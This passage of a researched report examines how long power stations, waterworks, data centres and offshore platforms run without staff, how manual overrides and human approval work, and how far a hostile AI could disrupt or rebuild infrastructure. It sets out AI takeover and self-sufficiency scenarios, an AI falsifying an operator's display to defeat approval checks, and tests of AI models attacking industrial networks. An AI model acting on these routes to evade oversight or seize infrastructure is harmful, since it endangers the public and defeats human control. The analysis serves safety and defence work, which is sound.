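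US rules on train crews show how unstable a staffing requirement can be. The Federal Railroad Administration proposed a two-person minimum in 2016, withdrew the proposal in 2019, and issued a rule in 2024 that required two people on most trains, with exceptions. Locomotive technology changed much less over those eight years than the policy did. By then, Rio Tinto was already running ore trains in Australia with no one on board. Several railways challenged the 2024 rule in court.

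Rules for ships are moving towards smaller crews. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) says that the code took effect on 1 July but is voluntary. The IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032.

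Under the code, every ship still has a human master with overall legal responsibility, but the master doesn't have to be on board. A master ashore could order a ship to stop, but couldn't put out a fire or free a jammed rudder. Autonomous ships must also comply with existing mandatory safety conventions, so adopting the code doesn't by itself let an owner send a ship to sea without a crew.

### Launching nuclear weapons

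Governments' clearest promises to keep people in control concern nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States committed to keeping a person "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decision to use them. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A month later, Congress put a similar principle into the annual defence law as a statement of policy. Russia doesn't appear to have made an equivalent public promise.

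These are political commitments, and other countries cannot inspect the software. They also allow AI to detect missiles and prepare options, which could strongly influence a leader's decision. Intercontinental missiles take about 30 minutes to arrive, so a leader may have only a few minutes to question a warning.

A person can help even when all the information comes through screens. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real first strike would involve many more, and ground radar hadn't confirmed the launches. He correctly reported the warning as a malfunction. He could do this because he had some evidence from outside the satellite system and his job left him room to reject its warning.

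### Running equipment by hand

Many industrial pumps and fans have a switch with three positions: hand, off and automatic. In automatic, the motor starter follows the PLC. In hand, the switch bypasses the PLC and runs the motor directly. In off, the motor doesn't run, whatever the software commands. Guelph requires physical switches of this kind on its motor starters. Designers include them mainly for testing and breakdowns, but they also protect against hostile commands.

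The switch also blocks useful commands. A pump left in the hand position may overflow a tank because it no longer stops at the upper level. If an electrician forgets to turn the switch back from off after a repair, nobody can start the pump remotely. Assessors should check the wiring, because some panels offer the three positions only as buttons on a touchscreen. Where an electronic drive controls a motor's speed, even a physical switch may depend on the drive's software.

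Running Guelph's utility by hand, with one person at each of its 35 facilities around the clock, would require about 147 employees. If somebody instead visited each site every four hours, and each visit took half an hour including the drive, four or five people would need to be on duty at any time, or about 18 employees in all. This would work only if the tanks held enough water to cover the hours between visits. Braham had only one plant, which its two public works employees could run by hand for a week.

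Staff also need to remember how to operate equipment by hand. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that automation leaves people with the most difficult situations while taking away the routine practice that prepares them. Some of the best evidence comes from aviation, where Stephen Casner and colleagues reported in 2014 on tests of 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the aircraft, even when they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. Plant operators may likewise remember how to turn a valve but struggle to work out which one to turn. There is much less direct evidence about plant operators, but a utility can test its own staff with regular drills.

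Ukraine's recovery from the 2015 power cut made some American senators worry that their own, more automated grid would be harder to restore by hand. A law passed in December 2019 set up a two-year pilot programme at national laboratories to study ways of isolating critical energy systems from attackers, including analog devices and manual controls. The law authorised $10 million for the programme but did not require utilities to install these devices or controls. Related work by the energy department led to a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering in 2022. Fitting selected backups is much cheaper than returning the grid to manual operation, which would also mean hiring and training thousands of people.

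### What a person in the loop can check

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. A light on the control panel had gone out when the control system signalled the valve to close, so the operators thought it had closed. They then reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, which helped cause a partial meltdown. Part 53 of the US nuclear regulations now requires plants to show directly whether such valves are open or closed (eCFR).

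An operator's screen can mislead in the same way, and an intruder can falsify what it shows. Suppose an operator catches 90% of harmful commands when the display is accurate and none when it is false. If the display is false half the time, the operator catches 45%. But if the same AI system both proposes the commands and controls the display, a hostile version could falsify the display whenever it proposed a harmful command, so requiring the operator to click "approve" would provide almost no protection.

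In December 2025, CISA and partner agencies in several countries published voluntary principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies recommend keeping people responsible for critical decisions and having safe ways to continue operating if the AI fails. They advise against relying on large language models for safety decisions and warn that operators may lose manual skills. An owner could follow the advice on human oversight by adding an approval button, but the button is much more useful if the operator also has readings that don't pass through the AI system.

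A worker at the valve can often get such readings. A traditional pressure gauge works without electronics. Its curved metal tube straightens slightly as the pressure rises, which moves a needle. The worker can also see the valve's position and hear the flow. But refinery field operators often open and close valves on radio instructions from the control room. If an AI system gave those instructions, a worker who didn't understand the wider process might carry out a harmful one by hand.

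Taking over by hand can also require more strength or time than people have. In March 2019, software on an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. The pilots cut power to the motor moving part of the tail and tried to use the backup hand wheel, but at that speed the force of the air made it extremely hard to turn. All 157 people on board died. A manual control that is easy to use on a stationary machine may be unusable in an emergency, so drills should test it under realistic loads wherever that is safe.

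## How long automated infrastructure runs without people

Staffing rules keep people in many control rooms, so owners rarely find out how long their equipment would run if everybody left. The evidence comes from engineers' estimates, sites designed to be empty and a few occasions when staff were missing. It covers both plants with nobody at the controls and plants where software does the operators' work. The first kind may stop because of an alarm that an operator could have cleared with a click, while the second can continue until something runs out, breaks or needs a reset on site.

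### Power stations

*When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* estimates how long North American power stations would keep running if their staff suddenly disappeared. The column, written some time after the 2003 blackout, answers a reader's joke question, but its author, Una, is an engineer who has spent many months in control rooms.

A coal station typically keeps enough coal in an outdoor pile for 45 to 60 days, but bulldozers have to push it onto a conveyor that fills bunkers inside the plant. Full bunkers hold 8 to 24 hours' supply, sometimes more. Operators also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Una expects many unattended stations to shut down automatically within 12 to 18 hours.

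Gas power stations get their fuel by pipeline, and experts told Una that most pipelines would keep their pressure for only one to three days without people. The simplest gas turbines need little attention. Una worked at a station where, for three days at a time, operators only turned the output down at night and up in the morning. Stations that also use the exhaust heat to make steam have more parts, and might run for a day or two without people.

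A nuclear station goes about 500 days between refuellings. Two operators told Una that a modern one might run unattended for a few days, perhaps a week. A reactor at Darlington, Ontario, ran for 1,106 days without a break, with a crew who refuelled it as it ran. That was a record when the run ended in 2021. At hydroelectric stations, the water behind the dam can last for weeks or months, and Una thinks most would run unattended for days or weeks.

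Wind turbines need no fuel, but they often need repairs. In a 2016 study by James Carroll and colleagues, about 350 offshore turbines needed an average of 8.3 unplanned repairs each per year, or about one every six weeks. Most were minor. Solar panels commonly last 25 years or more, but a solar farm usually stops when the grid goes down, because most inverters switch off. To keep running, it needs a battery and an inverter that can set the voltage and frequency by itself.

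### From one station to a whole grid

A grid can collapse long before most of its power stations would have stopped on their own, because supply has to match demand at all times. Suppose a grid has 200 equal stations, and each runs for a week on average before breaking down. A station then fails about every 50 minutes (168 hours / 200). If the grid has enough spare capacity to cover the loss of five stations, it runs short at the sixth failure, after about five hours. Automatic equipment would disconnect some customers to restore the balance, but stations would keep failing and nobody would restart them.

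Una guesses that the real grid would have scattered blackouts within four to six hours, become unstable across wide areas within 12, and fail across most of the United States and Canada within 24. Coal supplied about half of US electricity when Una wrote and now supplies less than a fifth, so empty coal bunkers would matter less today. But gas-fired power plants have largely replaced coal, and many of them depend on pipelines that need electricity.

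Operators sometimes have only minutes to act. Crump (2022) recounts in *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* that during the winter storm of February 2021, Texas couldn't generate enough electricity and had to disconnect customers. The grid operator said afterwards that the whole system had been 4 minutes and 37 seconds from collapse. Software could have ordered the same disconnections if it had had the authority.

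A strike in Nigeria shows how fast a grid can go down without its staff, but it is a poor test of how long one can run unattended. At about 1:15 a.m. on 3 June 2024, union members drove the operators out of a control room in Benin, according to the grid company's statement in allAfrica (2024). The national grid was down by 2:19. News Central's *Labour Unions Shut Down Nigeria’s National Grid* (2024) reports that generation fell from about 2,806 megawatts at midnight to 28 by 6 a.m. But the strikers had also shut down at least six substations, DW reports, and Nigeria's grid often collapses even with its staff present. The grid might have lasted longer if the operators had simply gone home.

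A small grid with its own generation is easier to keep running. National Geographic suggests that a community with solar or wind power, batteries and automatic controls could run its own grid for days, weeks or possibly years. That range is too wide to plan with, but the reasoning is sound, since such a grid needs no fuel deliveries and a failure at a distant power station can't shut it down.

### Data centres, waterworks and chip plants

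When a data centre loses grid power, batteries power it for a few minutes while diesel generators start. The Uptime Institute, whose ratings the industry widely uses, requires enough fuel for at least 12 hours, and many sites store enough for one or several days before someone has to bring more.

With steady power, a data centre loses capacity gradually as its chips fail. In 2024, Meta published a record of 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times, but people had to intervene substantially only three times, because software restarted the job on working machines. Roughly 200 of the interruptions came from GPUs or their memory. If each of those had permanently disabled a GPU, about 8% of the remaining GPUs would fail each year, and half of the original number would be gone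 after eight years.

The small waterworks described earlier would run out of chlorine in 30 hours, or out of stored water in about a day if the power failed.

Chip plants are far more sensitive to interruptions. In June 2019, a power cut of about 13 minutes hit the memory chip plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, that Toshiba's memory business shared with Western Digital, and production took about a month to return to normal. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of how long a chip plant could run without staff, but machines that need hands-on work every couple of weeks would start shutting down within days.

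The table assumes that the grid is still working, except in the rows for solar farms and data centres. The last column is a rough estimate.

| System | What stops it first with nobody at the controls | When | If software does the operators' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal station | Unanswered alarms, empty bunkers | 12–18 hours | About a day |
| Gas station | Low pipeline pressure, a fault | 1–3 days | Longer, if the pipeline's compressors keep running |
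| Nuclear station | A fault that needs an operator | Days to a week | Months at best, until maintenance or refuelling |
| Hydro station | A fault or a flood | Days or weeks | Weeks or months, until wear or debris stops it |
| Offshore wind turbine | A fault | Often within weeks | About six weeks on average |
| Solar farm | Collapse of the grid | With the grid | Years, with batteries and suitable inverters |
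| Data centre on generators | Lack of fuel | 12 hours to a few days | Little change |
| Small waterworks | Empty chlorine tank | 30 hours | No change |
| Chip plant | A power cut, machines needing work | Probably days | Days or weeks |

Software control adds the most running time without people at nuclear and hydroelectric stations, which have plenty of fuel or water on site. It adds hardly any at waterworks, where someone has to fill a tank.

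### Hydro stations with nobody on site

Many hydro stations normally have no staff. PES, a trade magazine, quotes a manager at the Norwegian power company Statkraft as saying that two of its stations, Straumsmo and Innset, operate unmanned. People still visit unstaffed stations to inspect them. *Session 6 Day to Day Operations*, a 2024 presentation on running hydro plants, sets inspection rounds every week at unstaffed plants and every shift at staffed ones.

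Sensors can take over some of those rounds, but they don't replace worn parts. Statkraft's *Machine learning teaching power plants to speak* describes a turbine whose data showed small changes. Engineers scheduled an inspection for three weeks later, but a bearing failed 12 hours before the inspection.

A worse failure happened at Braskereidfoss, an unstaffed Norwegian power station, during Storm Hans in August 2023. Staff checked the site around midnight and moved on. As the river rose, alarms sounded at the control centre in Lillehammer, but the operators were dealing with emergencies at several other sites and didn't notice the alarms. The three floodgates stayed shut. Water flowed over the dam and into the station, knocking out the generators, the emergency generator and the motors that open the gates. Part of the dam then washed away.

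Hafslund Eco Vannkraft's *Investigation of adverse event at Braskereidfoss Dam, Våler Municipality* (2023) found no technical fault. The gates worked, but only an operator's command could open them, and there was no automatic system to open them without one. The owner now plans to add such a system. A simple gate controlled by the water level might have saved the station, which had run for long periods with nobody on site but lasted only a few hours without anyone's attention once the river flooded.

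### Offshore platforms and a data centre under the sea

Oil companies have strong reasons to keep people off small platforms, since every visit takes a helicopter or a ship. *Unmanned Wellhead Platforms* (Nielsen, 2016), a study for Norway's petroleum directorate, counted more than 1,000 unmanned platforms in the US part of the Gulf of Mexico and 148 in British waters. It divides them into five types. The visits per year in the table are calculated from the study's intervals between visits.

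| Type | Equipment | Visits a year | Hours of work on board a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Helideck, crane, fire-water system, processing equipment | 50 to several hundred | Not given |
| 1 | Helideck and crane | 13–26 | 5,000–6,000 |
| 2 | Small crane, no helideck | 10–17 | 1,500–3,000 |
| 3 | No crane, processing or fire water | 0.5–2 | Under 500 |
| 4 | One or two wells on a small deck | 26–104 | Not given |

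The hours exclude work on the wells, and the type 3 figures are theoretical. A type 1 platform has nobody on board most of the time but still needs about three full-time jobs' worth of labour.

Designers lengthened the gaps between visits mainly by removing equipment. Diesel engines break down, so a power cable from another platform is better. Fire extinguishers and life rafts need regular inspection, so visiting crews can bring their own. When a part fails, workers replace the whole module instead of repairing the part. Many platforms need somebody on board to reset them after certain shutdowns, but operators can check a type 3 platform through cameras and reset it remotely.

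Type 4 platforms have the simplest design but get far more visits than type 3. They are usually close to shore and easy to reach by boat, so their owners had less reason to design them to need fewer visits. The time between visits to a site is therefore only a lower bound on how long it could run without people.

Equinor's *Production start at Oseberg Vestflanken 2* (2018) calls Oseberg H the first unmanned platform on the Norwegian shelf, although Nielsen had already counted five, which had more equipment than Oseberg H. Offshore Energy's *Oseberg Vestflanken 2 Field Comes On Stream* reports a plan for one or two maintenance campaigns a year. These campaigns can be large. Havtil (2025), Norway's offshore safety regulator, reports that 18 people were on Oseberg H in May 2025 when the hydraulics failed on the gangway to their ship. Helicopters took them off, and the platform shut down.

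The Munin platform at Yggdrasil, a group of North Sea fields due to start production in 2027, has no living quarters, lifeboats or helideck. Ulstein's *Yggdrasil defining the future of oil and gas* (2026) quotes a manager who says staff on shore can start, run and shut down the whole process plant without help from anyone offshore. Robots may also take over some inspections. Offshore's *Taurob robot begins trial run on North Sea Fenris platform* (2026) describes a trial that will measure reliability and cost, among other things.

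Microsoft tried a similar approach with computers. In 2018 it sank a sealed steel cylinder containing 855 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, and left it for just over two years. Nobody could repair anything inside. Six servers failed (0.7%), compared with eight of 135 (5.9%) in a parallel test on land. Microsoft's engineers suspected that fewer failed underwater because the cylinder was filled with dry nitrogen, which causes less corrosion than air, and because nobody was there to bump into components. The company has since ended the project.

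The undersea servers show that ordinary computers can run for years without maintenance. But their electricity came through a cable from the Orkney grid, so people on land were still maintaining the power supply, which is usually the first thing to need attention.

### What the pandemic showed about minimum crews

According to IEEE-USA's *PES Report Ensuring Service Continuity During the Pandemic*, the US energy department and the organisation that sets grid reliability standards warned in 2010 that a pandemic would threaten the grid by removing critical staff, without initially damaging equipment. In 2020, utilities had to decide which staff they couldn't operate without.

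Grid control rooms need few people. Electric Energy Online reports that a utility's control centre typically has more than a dozen people in a room, working in three shifts, with at least one backup site. In spring 2020, New York's grid operator had about three dozen staff live on site to protect them from infection. They could balance the state's grid, but thousands of other people still ran power stations and repaired lines.

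Power stations drew up longer lists of essential staff. EPRI (2020), an electricity research institute, found that maintenance workers, chemists, fuel handlers, engineers and managers all counted as essential in some capacity. Some plants kept these groups at normal staffing levels, while others cut them to a minimum. EPRI also lists deferred maintenance among the risks to reliability, so a minimum crew may be able to run a plant for months only by putting off maintenance.

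Fewer people can staff a site if each works longer hours. In March 2020 the US nuclear regulator said it would consider exemptions from its limits on working hours, Power Magazine reports. The exemptions would let staff work up to 86 hours in a week, so two people could briefly fill a post that normally takes about four.

### Would an AI that killed everyone doom itself?

These running times matter to a dispute about AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky has written that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everyone on Earth falling dead within the same second. In a 2023 essay for the research group AI Impacts, Jeffrey Heninger replied that the AI would then probably doom itself too.

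Heninger argues that AI needs electricity, and that people run the power stations and make the spare parts. GPUs last about five to seven years, and replacing them takes one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. Much of the knowledge is in the heads of engineers in a few places. An AI might work out how to do all this, but unless it had practised, it would be risking its existence on untested skills. It would be hard for an AI to practise making chips or maintaining its own grid without people noticing. The AI could instead coerce or persuade people to help, but it would need a very large number of them around the world.

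The argument assumes an AI with long-term goals, as Heninger acknowledges. An AI that didn't care about surviving could still kill everyone. The argument also applies only if the AI kills everyone suddenly. An AI that took power and kept people working would not face the same problem.

A reader objects in a comment under the essay that it doesn't look at the obstacles from the AI's side and so misses obvious ways round them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed one. He imagines that everybody has died and that one AI, about as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, runs on a chip connected to a solar panel and controls two robots. The robots build more robots from salvaged parts and collect more chips and panels from houses and data centres, each set of which runs another copy of the AI. Byrnes expects solar cells to last 30 years and well-kept GPUs to last decades,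 which would give the AI plenty of time to learn to make chips. It could use slower and simpler machines than today's, since it wouldn't have to compete on cost.

In the same discussion, an opponent objected that the power supply would fail within days or weeks. Una's estimates support this for the grid as a whole. But Byrnes had chosen solar panels so that the AI wouldn't need the grid, and the opponent then conceded that an AI powered this way could slowly rebuild.

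Whether the solar panels could power the AI depends on how much computing it needs. A leading recent GPU draws about 700 watts. A 400-watt panel averages perhaps 70 watts over day and night, so one such chip needs about ten panels and a battery. The panels on one house would be enough for an AI that needs one chip, but an AI that needs 10,000 would have to find and maintain about 100,000 panels before it could run. Byrnes believes that human-level intelligence needs little computing, and says that the plan could stall if this is wrong.

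The robots also have to build replacements faster than they break down. Suppose a robot lasts 20 weeks before it fails beyond repair and spends half that time on repairs and scavenging, which leaves ten weeks for building. If a new robot takes five weeks of work, each robot builds two and the population grows. If it takes 15 weeks, each builds only two thirds of a robot and the population dies out. Another forum objection is that copies made from scrap would be less precise and less reliable than the originals, so each generation would build fewer replacements than the last. Nobody has tested this, and it is a bigger weakness in the plan than the chips, which would wear out slowly and exist in huge numbers.

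Una estimates that hydro stations could run for weeks without people, and months are possible with software at the controls and luck with floods. The operators Una asked expected a nuclear station to run for a week at most with nobody in charge. A nuclear station also normally shuts down when the grid collapses. It then needs power to cool the reactor, and US plants generally store about seven days' diesel for that. Others in these discussions claim that the AI would have time to prepare because both kinds of station can run autonomously for weeks or months, but for nuclear stations this confuses how long the fuel lasts with how long the station can run.

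An AI that planned ahead could do better, for example by separating a hydro station and a nearby data centre from the grid. Heninger's point about detection applies here too, although connecting a data centre directly to a power station is now an ordinary business deal. His argument is convincing if an AI killed everyone today without preparation, but much weaker if it had first spent years openly helping its owners automate their power supplies.

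### How soon could AI be self-sufficient?

In January 2026 Cotra defined self-sufficient AI as a set of AI systems, with the physical infrastructure they depend on, that could make copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. This is much harder than running unattended, because the AI systems would have to mine quartz, make chips, and build power stations and robots, as well as repair what they already had. She thought self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

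The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at under 10%. His median estimate is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Cotra and Lee explain their disagreement in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation in Asterisk magazine.

Cotra and Lee disagree first about what holds robots back. Cotra thinks it is mostly their AI. Manufacturers already build thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, so better AI could quickly make existing robots useful. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from good enough, especially the hands, which lack a human's sense of touch and fine control.

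Lee emphasizes repair even more. A human body can work for decades, while a prototype robot may run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Starship's delivery robots seemed to work well when he saw them six years earlier, but they still aren't everywhere, and he suspects maintenance costs are part of the reason. Once a robot with all the necessary abilities exists, he expects that producing hundreds of millions of cheap, repairable ones will take another 10 to 20 years.

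He also expects companies to prefer specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job and to pay a person to do the rest. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over many of the remaining tasks at around the same time, just as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. She adds that very capable AI might bypass robots by inventing tiny self-replicating machines. Lee thinks inventing them could take decades.

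Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the chip industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because much of the industry's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing and don't write it down. Cotra expects companies to have trained AI on much of this knowledge before then, because automating chip production is profitable. She also expects more capable AI to be quicker at working things out by trial and error. Lee isn't sure that replacing the technicians would make a plant much more productive, so the incentive to automate may be weaker than Cotra expects.

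The evidence from unattended sites favours Lee's view of the present, since even the best sites rely on visiting crews or on people elsewhere. It also gives some support to Cotra's view of the future. Microsoft and the oil companies reduced the need for repairs by changing the equipment, without using robots, and AI systems could design many more machines that need less repair. But people still have to build the replacements, and sealing servers does not help with other work such as mining quartz.

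In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra writes that removing people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output by 100%. The drop would be total only once stocks ran out, because a hydro station or an oil platform would keep running for a while. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines alone could keep a sector producing something, however badly, and "parity" for the point at which removing the AI would do more damage than removing the people.

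Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today. She wants somebody to map every task in producing chips and power, record whether people or machines do it, and track how the number of people changes. She argues that the number matters for judging the danger because AI that needed only a few thousand people could perhaps coerce or recruit them. Lee doubts that the number could fall so far while mines, forests and cables are spread across the world, because a mine in Chile that needs a person for 1% of the work needs that person on site.

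Suppose AI needs 30 million people today. By the productivity formula given earlier, if machines took over 95–99% of the work and output stayed the same, AI would still need between 300,000 and 1.5 million people. Getting down to 10,000 would require automating about 99.97% of the work, or about 99.997% if the AI population also grew tenfold.

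## Whether remote control can build or only disrupt

Software that depends on people to refill tanks and replace parts can still do a lot between their visits, but how much depends on whether the aim is to make something or to stop something. Making a product usually requires every step to work, so one failed step may be enough to stop production.

Suppose a product takes 50 steps, and each step independently has a 0.95 probability of being fully commandable by software. The probability that software can command the whole chain is

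0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08.

Now suppose an intruder has a 0.05 probability of being able to stop any given step. The probability of being able to stop at least one is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

For an even chance of commanding the whole chain, the probability for each step would have to be about 0.986.

### What the calculation leaves out

Steps in a real plant aren't independent, because one operator's account may give access to most of them and one power supply may feed them all. If a single account controlled all 50 steps, the builder's chance would rise to 0.95 and the saboteur's would fall to 0.05. Real plants are somewhere between that extreme and full independence.

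People also work around failures. If staff quickly fix or bypass 90% of them, each step works with probability 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.995. The builder then has a 78% chance of completing the chain, and the saboteur has a 22% chance of causing a stoppage that lasts. But staff do this for the plant's owner and its customers, and they would undo an intruder's work, so an intruder who tried to make something would get little of this help.

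The calculation also counts any stoppage as a success for the saboteur. At Braham, the Minnesota town whose water plant intruders shut down in July 2026, the stoppage lasted about two hours after an operator found it. Cutting off a whole country's supply of a product is much harder. If 20 plants make the product and a saboteur has a 0.92 chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all 20 is about 0.2. If staff fix 90% of the failures, that chance is practically zero. A saboteur who wants a large and lasting effect therefore needs many things to go right, as a builder does.

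### Why sabotage often achieves little

In *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012), the political scientist Thomas Rid similarly argued that an act of war must be violent, political and a means to an end, and that no cyberattack on record met all three conditions. He classed such attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion.

Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) examined the cyberattack that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Lindsay found that the attack required the intelligence and engineering resources of a powerful state and set back enrichment only slightly. He concluded that such weapons mostly help strong countries against weak ones.

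In *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer (2021) offers a more general explanation, arguing that speed, intensity and control work against one another in cyber operations, so a gain in one tends to reduce the other two. An intruder has to use somebody else's system without the owner noticing. Working quickly leaves less time to learn how the plant behaves, and a larger effect is easier for the owner to notice and gives them more reason to respond. According to a summary by the German podcast Percepticon, fast operations usually have small effects, while serious ones such as power cuts take a very long time to prepare and are vulnerable to countermeasures.

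Past attacks mostly fit this pattern. Stuxnet took years to develop and broke machines, but it also spread to around 100,000 computers, most of which had nothing to do with uranium enrichment. The intruders who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 had been in the power companies' networks for at least six months, but the power was back within six hours. In Minnesota, intruders hit more than 30 water systems in two days, but most of the systems kept supplying water as usual.

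Maschmeyer developed the theory from the conflict in Ukraine, so the Ukrainian cases can't count as independent support for it. The public also doesn't know how much damage the intruders intended. Healey (2022) objects in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"* that the theory ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* that the trade-off applies wherever operations depend on secret exploitation, and that these operations become less effective as their goal becomes more important and urgent.

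Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) gives a simpler reason why serious damage is rare: few attackers understand the machinery. It draws on a review by the security company Kaspersky of about 40 attacks on industrial organisations, covering the second quarter of 2026. Only a handful reached any machinery. In one of those, an intruder destroyed the compressors of a refrigeration system at an Israeli food producer, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. Few other attacks are known to have ruined heavy equipment.

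Malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants had no effect on them, because a programming error made it delete itself and the part meant to affect the equipment was unfinished. Help Net Security attributes the difference between this case and the one at a food plant to the food plant intruder's knowledge of refrigeration.

### What AI models have done in tests

If attackers mainly lack expertise, AI could remove much of that obstacle. In August 2026, Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* reported that AI was reducing the time, cost and expertise needed to exploit existing weaknesses. US officials had warned that hackers were using an AI-written program against a type of device involved in the attacks on waterworks. Axios said those attacks had caused only limited disruption.

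In an earlier case, an intruder using Anthropic's Claude model was looking for data to steal in the office network of the water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Claude identified a gateway to the utility's industrial equipment as valuable, but the attempt to get through it failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the intruder ever saw what was behind it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built simulated networks for them to attack, including one called Cooling Tower that focuses on operational technology. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had failed to complete Cooling Tower. The model got stuck in the office-computing parts, so the test showed little about what it could do with industrial equipment. A newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in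 three of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Nobody was defending the network, and the model started with access to it.

AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models exceeded that trend. In December it reported results for Zero Energy, a better-protected simulation of a research company's network rather than a plant. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the faster model took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, no people were defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a better starting position than intended.

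*Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a test of AI models on a laboratory copy of a factory network, which the US government contractor Booz Allen built with real controllers. The models achieved all eight objectives and moved a robot arm. In one run, a model took just over 16 minutes to get from the edge of the network to the control equipment. The models had to wait for a person's approval before any physical action, so a real attack could take more or less time to have a physical effect. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one run a local setting prevented a motor from starting.

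The security company Frenos tested only planning. It gave ten models information about possible targets and asked for complete plans, 2,520 times in all. Sabin (2026) reports in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* that three models succeeded in about 90% of attempts, while three others that Frenos also considered leading models succeeded in 18% to 32%. Frenos didn't name the models. Both companies sell security services, but their results are consistent with AISI's.

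Defenders can use the same abilities. Anthropic reports that researchers at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. This took far less time than a human expert would have needed, so a utility can find and fix more weaknesses.

AI therefore weakens the trade-off between speed and intensity by helping an attacker learn about a plant faster. It helps much less with physical limits, such as a relief valve that no command can hold shut. None of these tests measured how long an attack would keep a real plant out of service or how much equipment it would break.

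### Many sites at once

Past outages may also be a poor guide to what would happen if AI let attackers reach many sites at once. The recorded outages were short partly because there were enough people to deal with them. Suppose a region's contractors can restore five plants a day. They would need two days to restore ten plants but 100 days to restore 500, even if the damage at each plant were the same.

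This matters most for sites with no staff of their own and for utilities that share contractors or spare parts. Braham's employees could restore their plant themselves, so attacks on other towns would not necessarily have slowed them down.

### Building with permission

An AI system that buys access as a customer or is given it by an owner can build things that an intruder could hardly ever make in secret. It might order machined parts through a website or experiments from a cloud laboratory, and people would load the machines, clear jams and send out the results.

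GPT-5's six-month protein project at Ginkgo depended on staff who prepared the ingredients and fixed problems by hand. An intruder secretly controlling the same instruments couldn't have asked for this help, and somebody would probably have noticed the missing supplies long before the six months were over.

Software that is allowed to run a business may not run it well. In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its office for about a month, while people stocked the shelves. The shop lost money, but current models are much more capable, so the loss is weak evidence of how well one would run a business today. The experiment does show that a shopkeeper needs little physical ability if others handle the goods.

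The limits on sabotage that Maschmeyer describes also apply much less to authorised access. An AI system with an operator's account doesn't have to hide while it learns how a plant works. It may have years of readings to study and staff who answer its questions. If it then became hostile, or somebody took over its account, it could act quickly and with detailed knowledge of the plant, which few intruders have managed.

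### Karnofsky on AIs without bodies

The writer Holden Karnofsky argues in the Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs could be extremely dangerous without bodies. He sets aside why AIs might attack people, assumes that human-level AIs have launched a coordinated attack, and asks whether they could win.

His argument relies on numbers more than on superhuman intelligence. Using estimates by Cotra, he supposes that training the first such AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ a second. The computers that trained it could then supply

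10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds

of running time, or about 300 million years. That is enough to run some 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers.

Karnofsky argues that AIs could act physically by recruiting human allies, operating robots and military equipment remotely, and paying for what they needed. Allies could buy land and servers in their own names, so the authorities might not recognise an AI's headquarters. He compares the AIs to a huge population of skilled people on another planet trying to bring down civilisation over the internet, and thinks that should worry anyone.

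Comparing AIs to people on another planet is a good answer to the claim that an AI without hands has no physical power, because those people could hire a machine shop as easily as people in the next town could. But even 300 million of them couldn't change a worn bearing themselves, so their physical power would depend on how many people or robots worked for them. A few allies could rent a building full of servers, but building a large arsenal would take many more, and each additional recruit or supplier might become suspicious.

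An AI in this position wouldn't have to be self-sufficient, because it could buy electricity and chips from companies that didn't know its plans. It could use the labour of millions of people this way without recruiting them. But Heninger's argument implies that this dependence would also give the AI a reason not to disrupt infrastructure widely until it had automated its supply chain.

### How long would it take to build something new?

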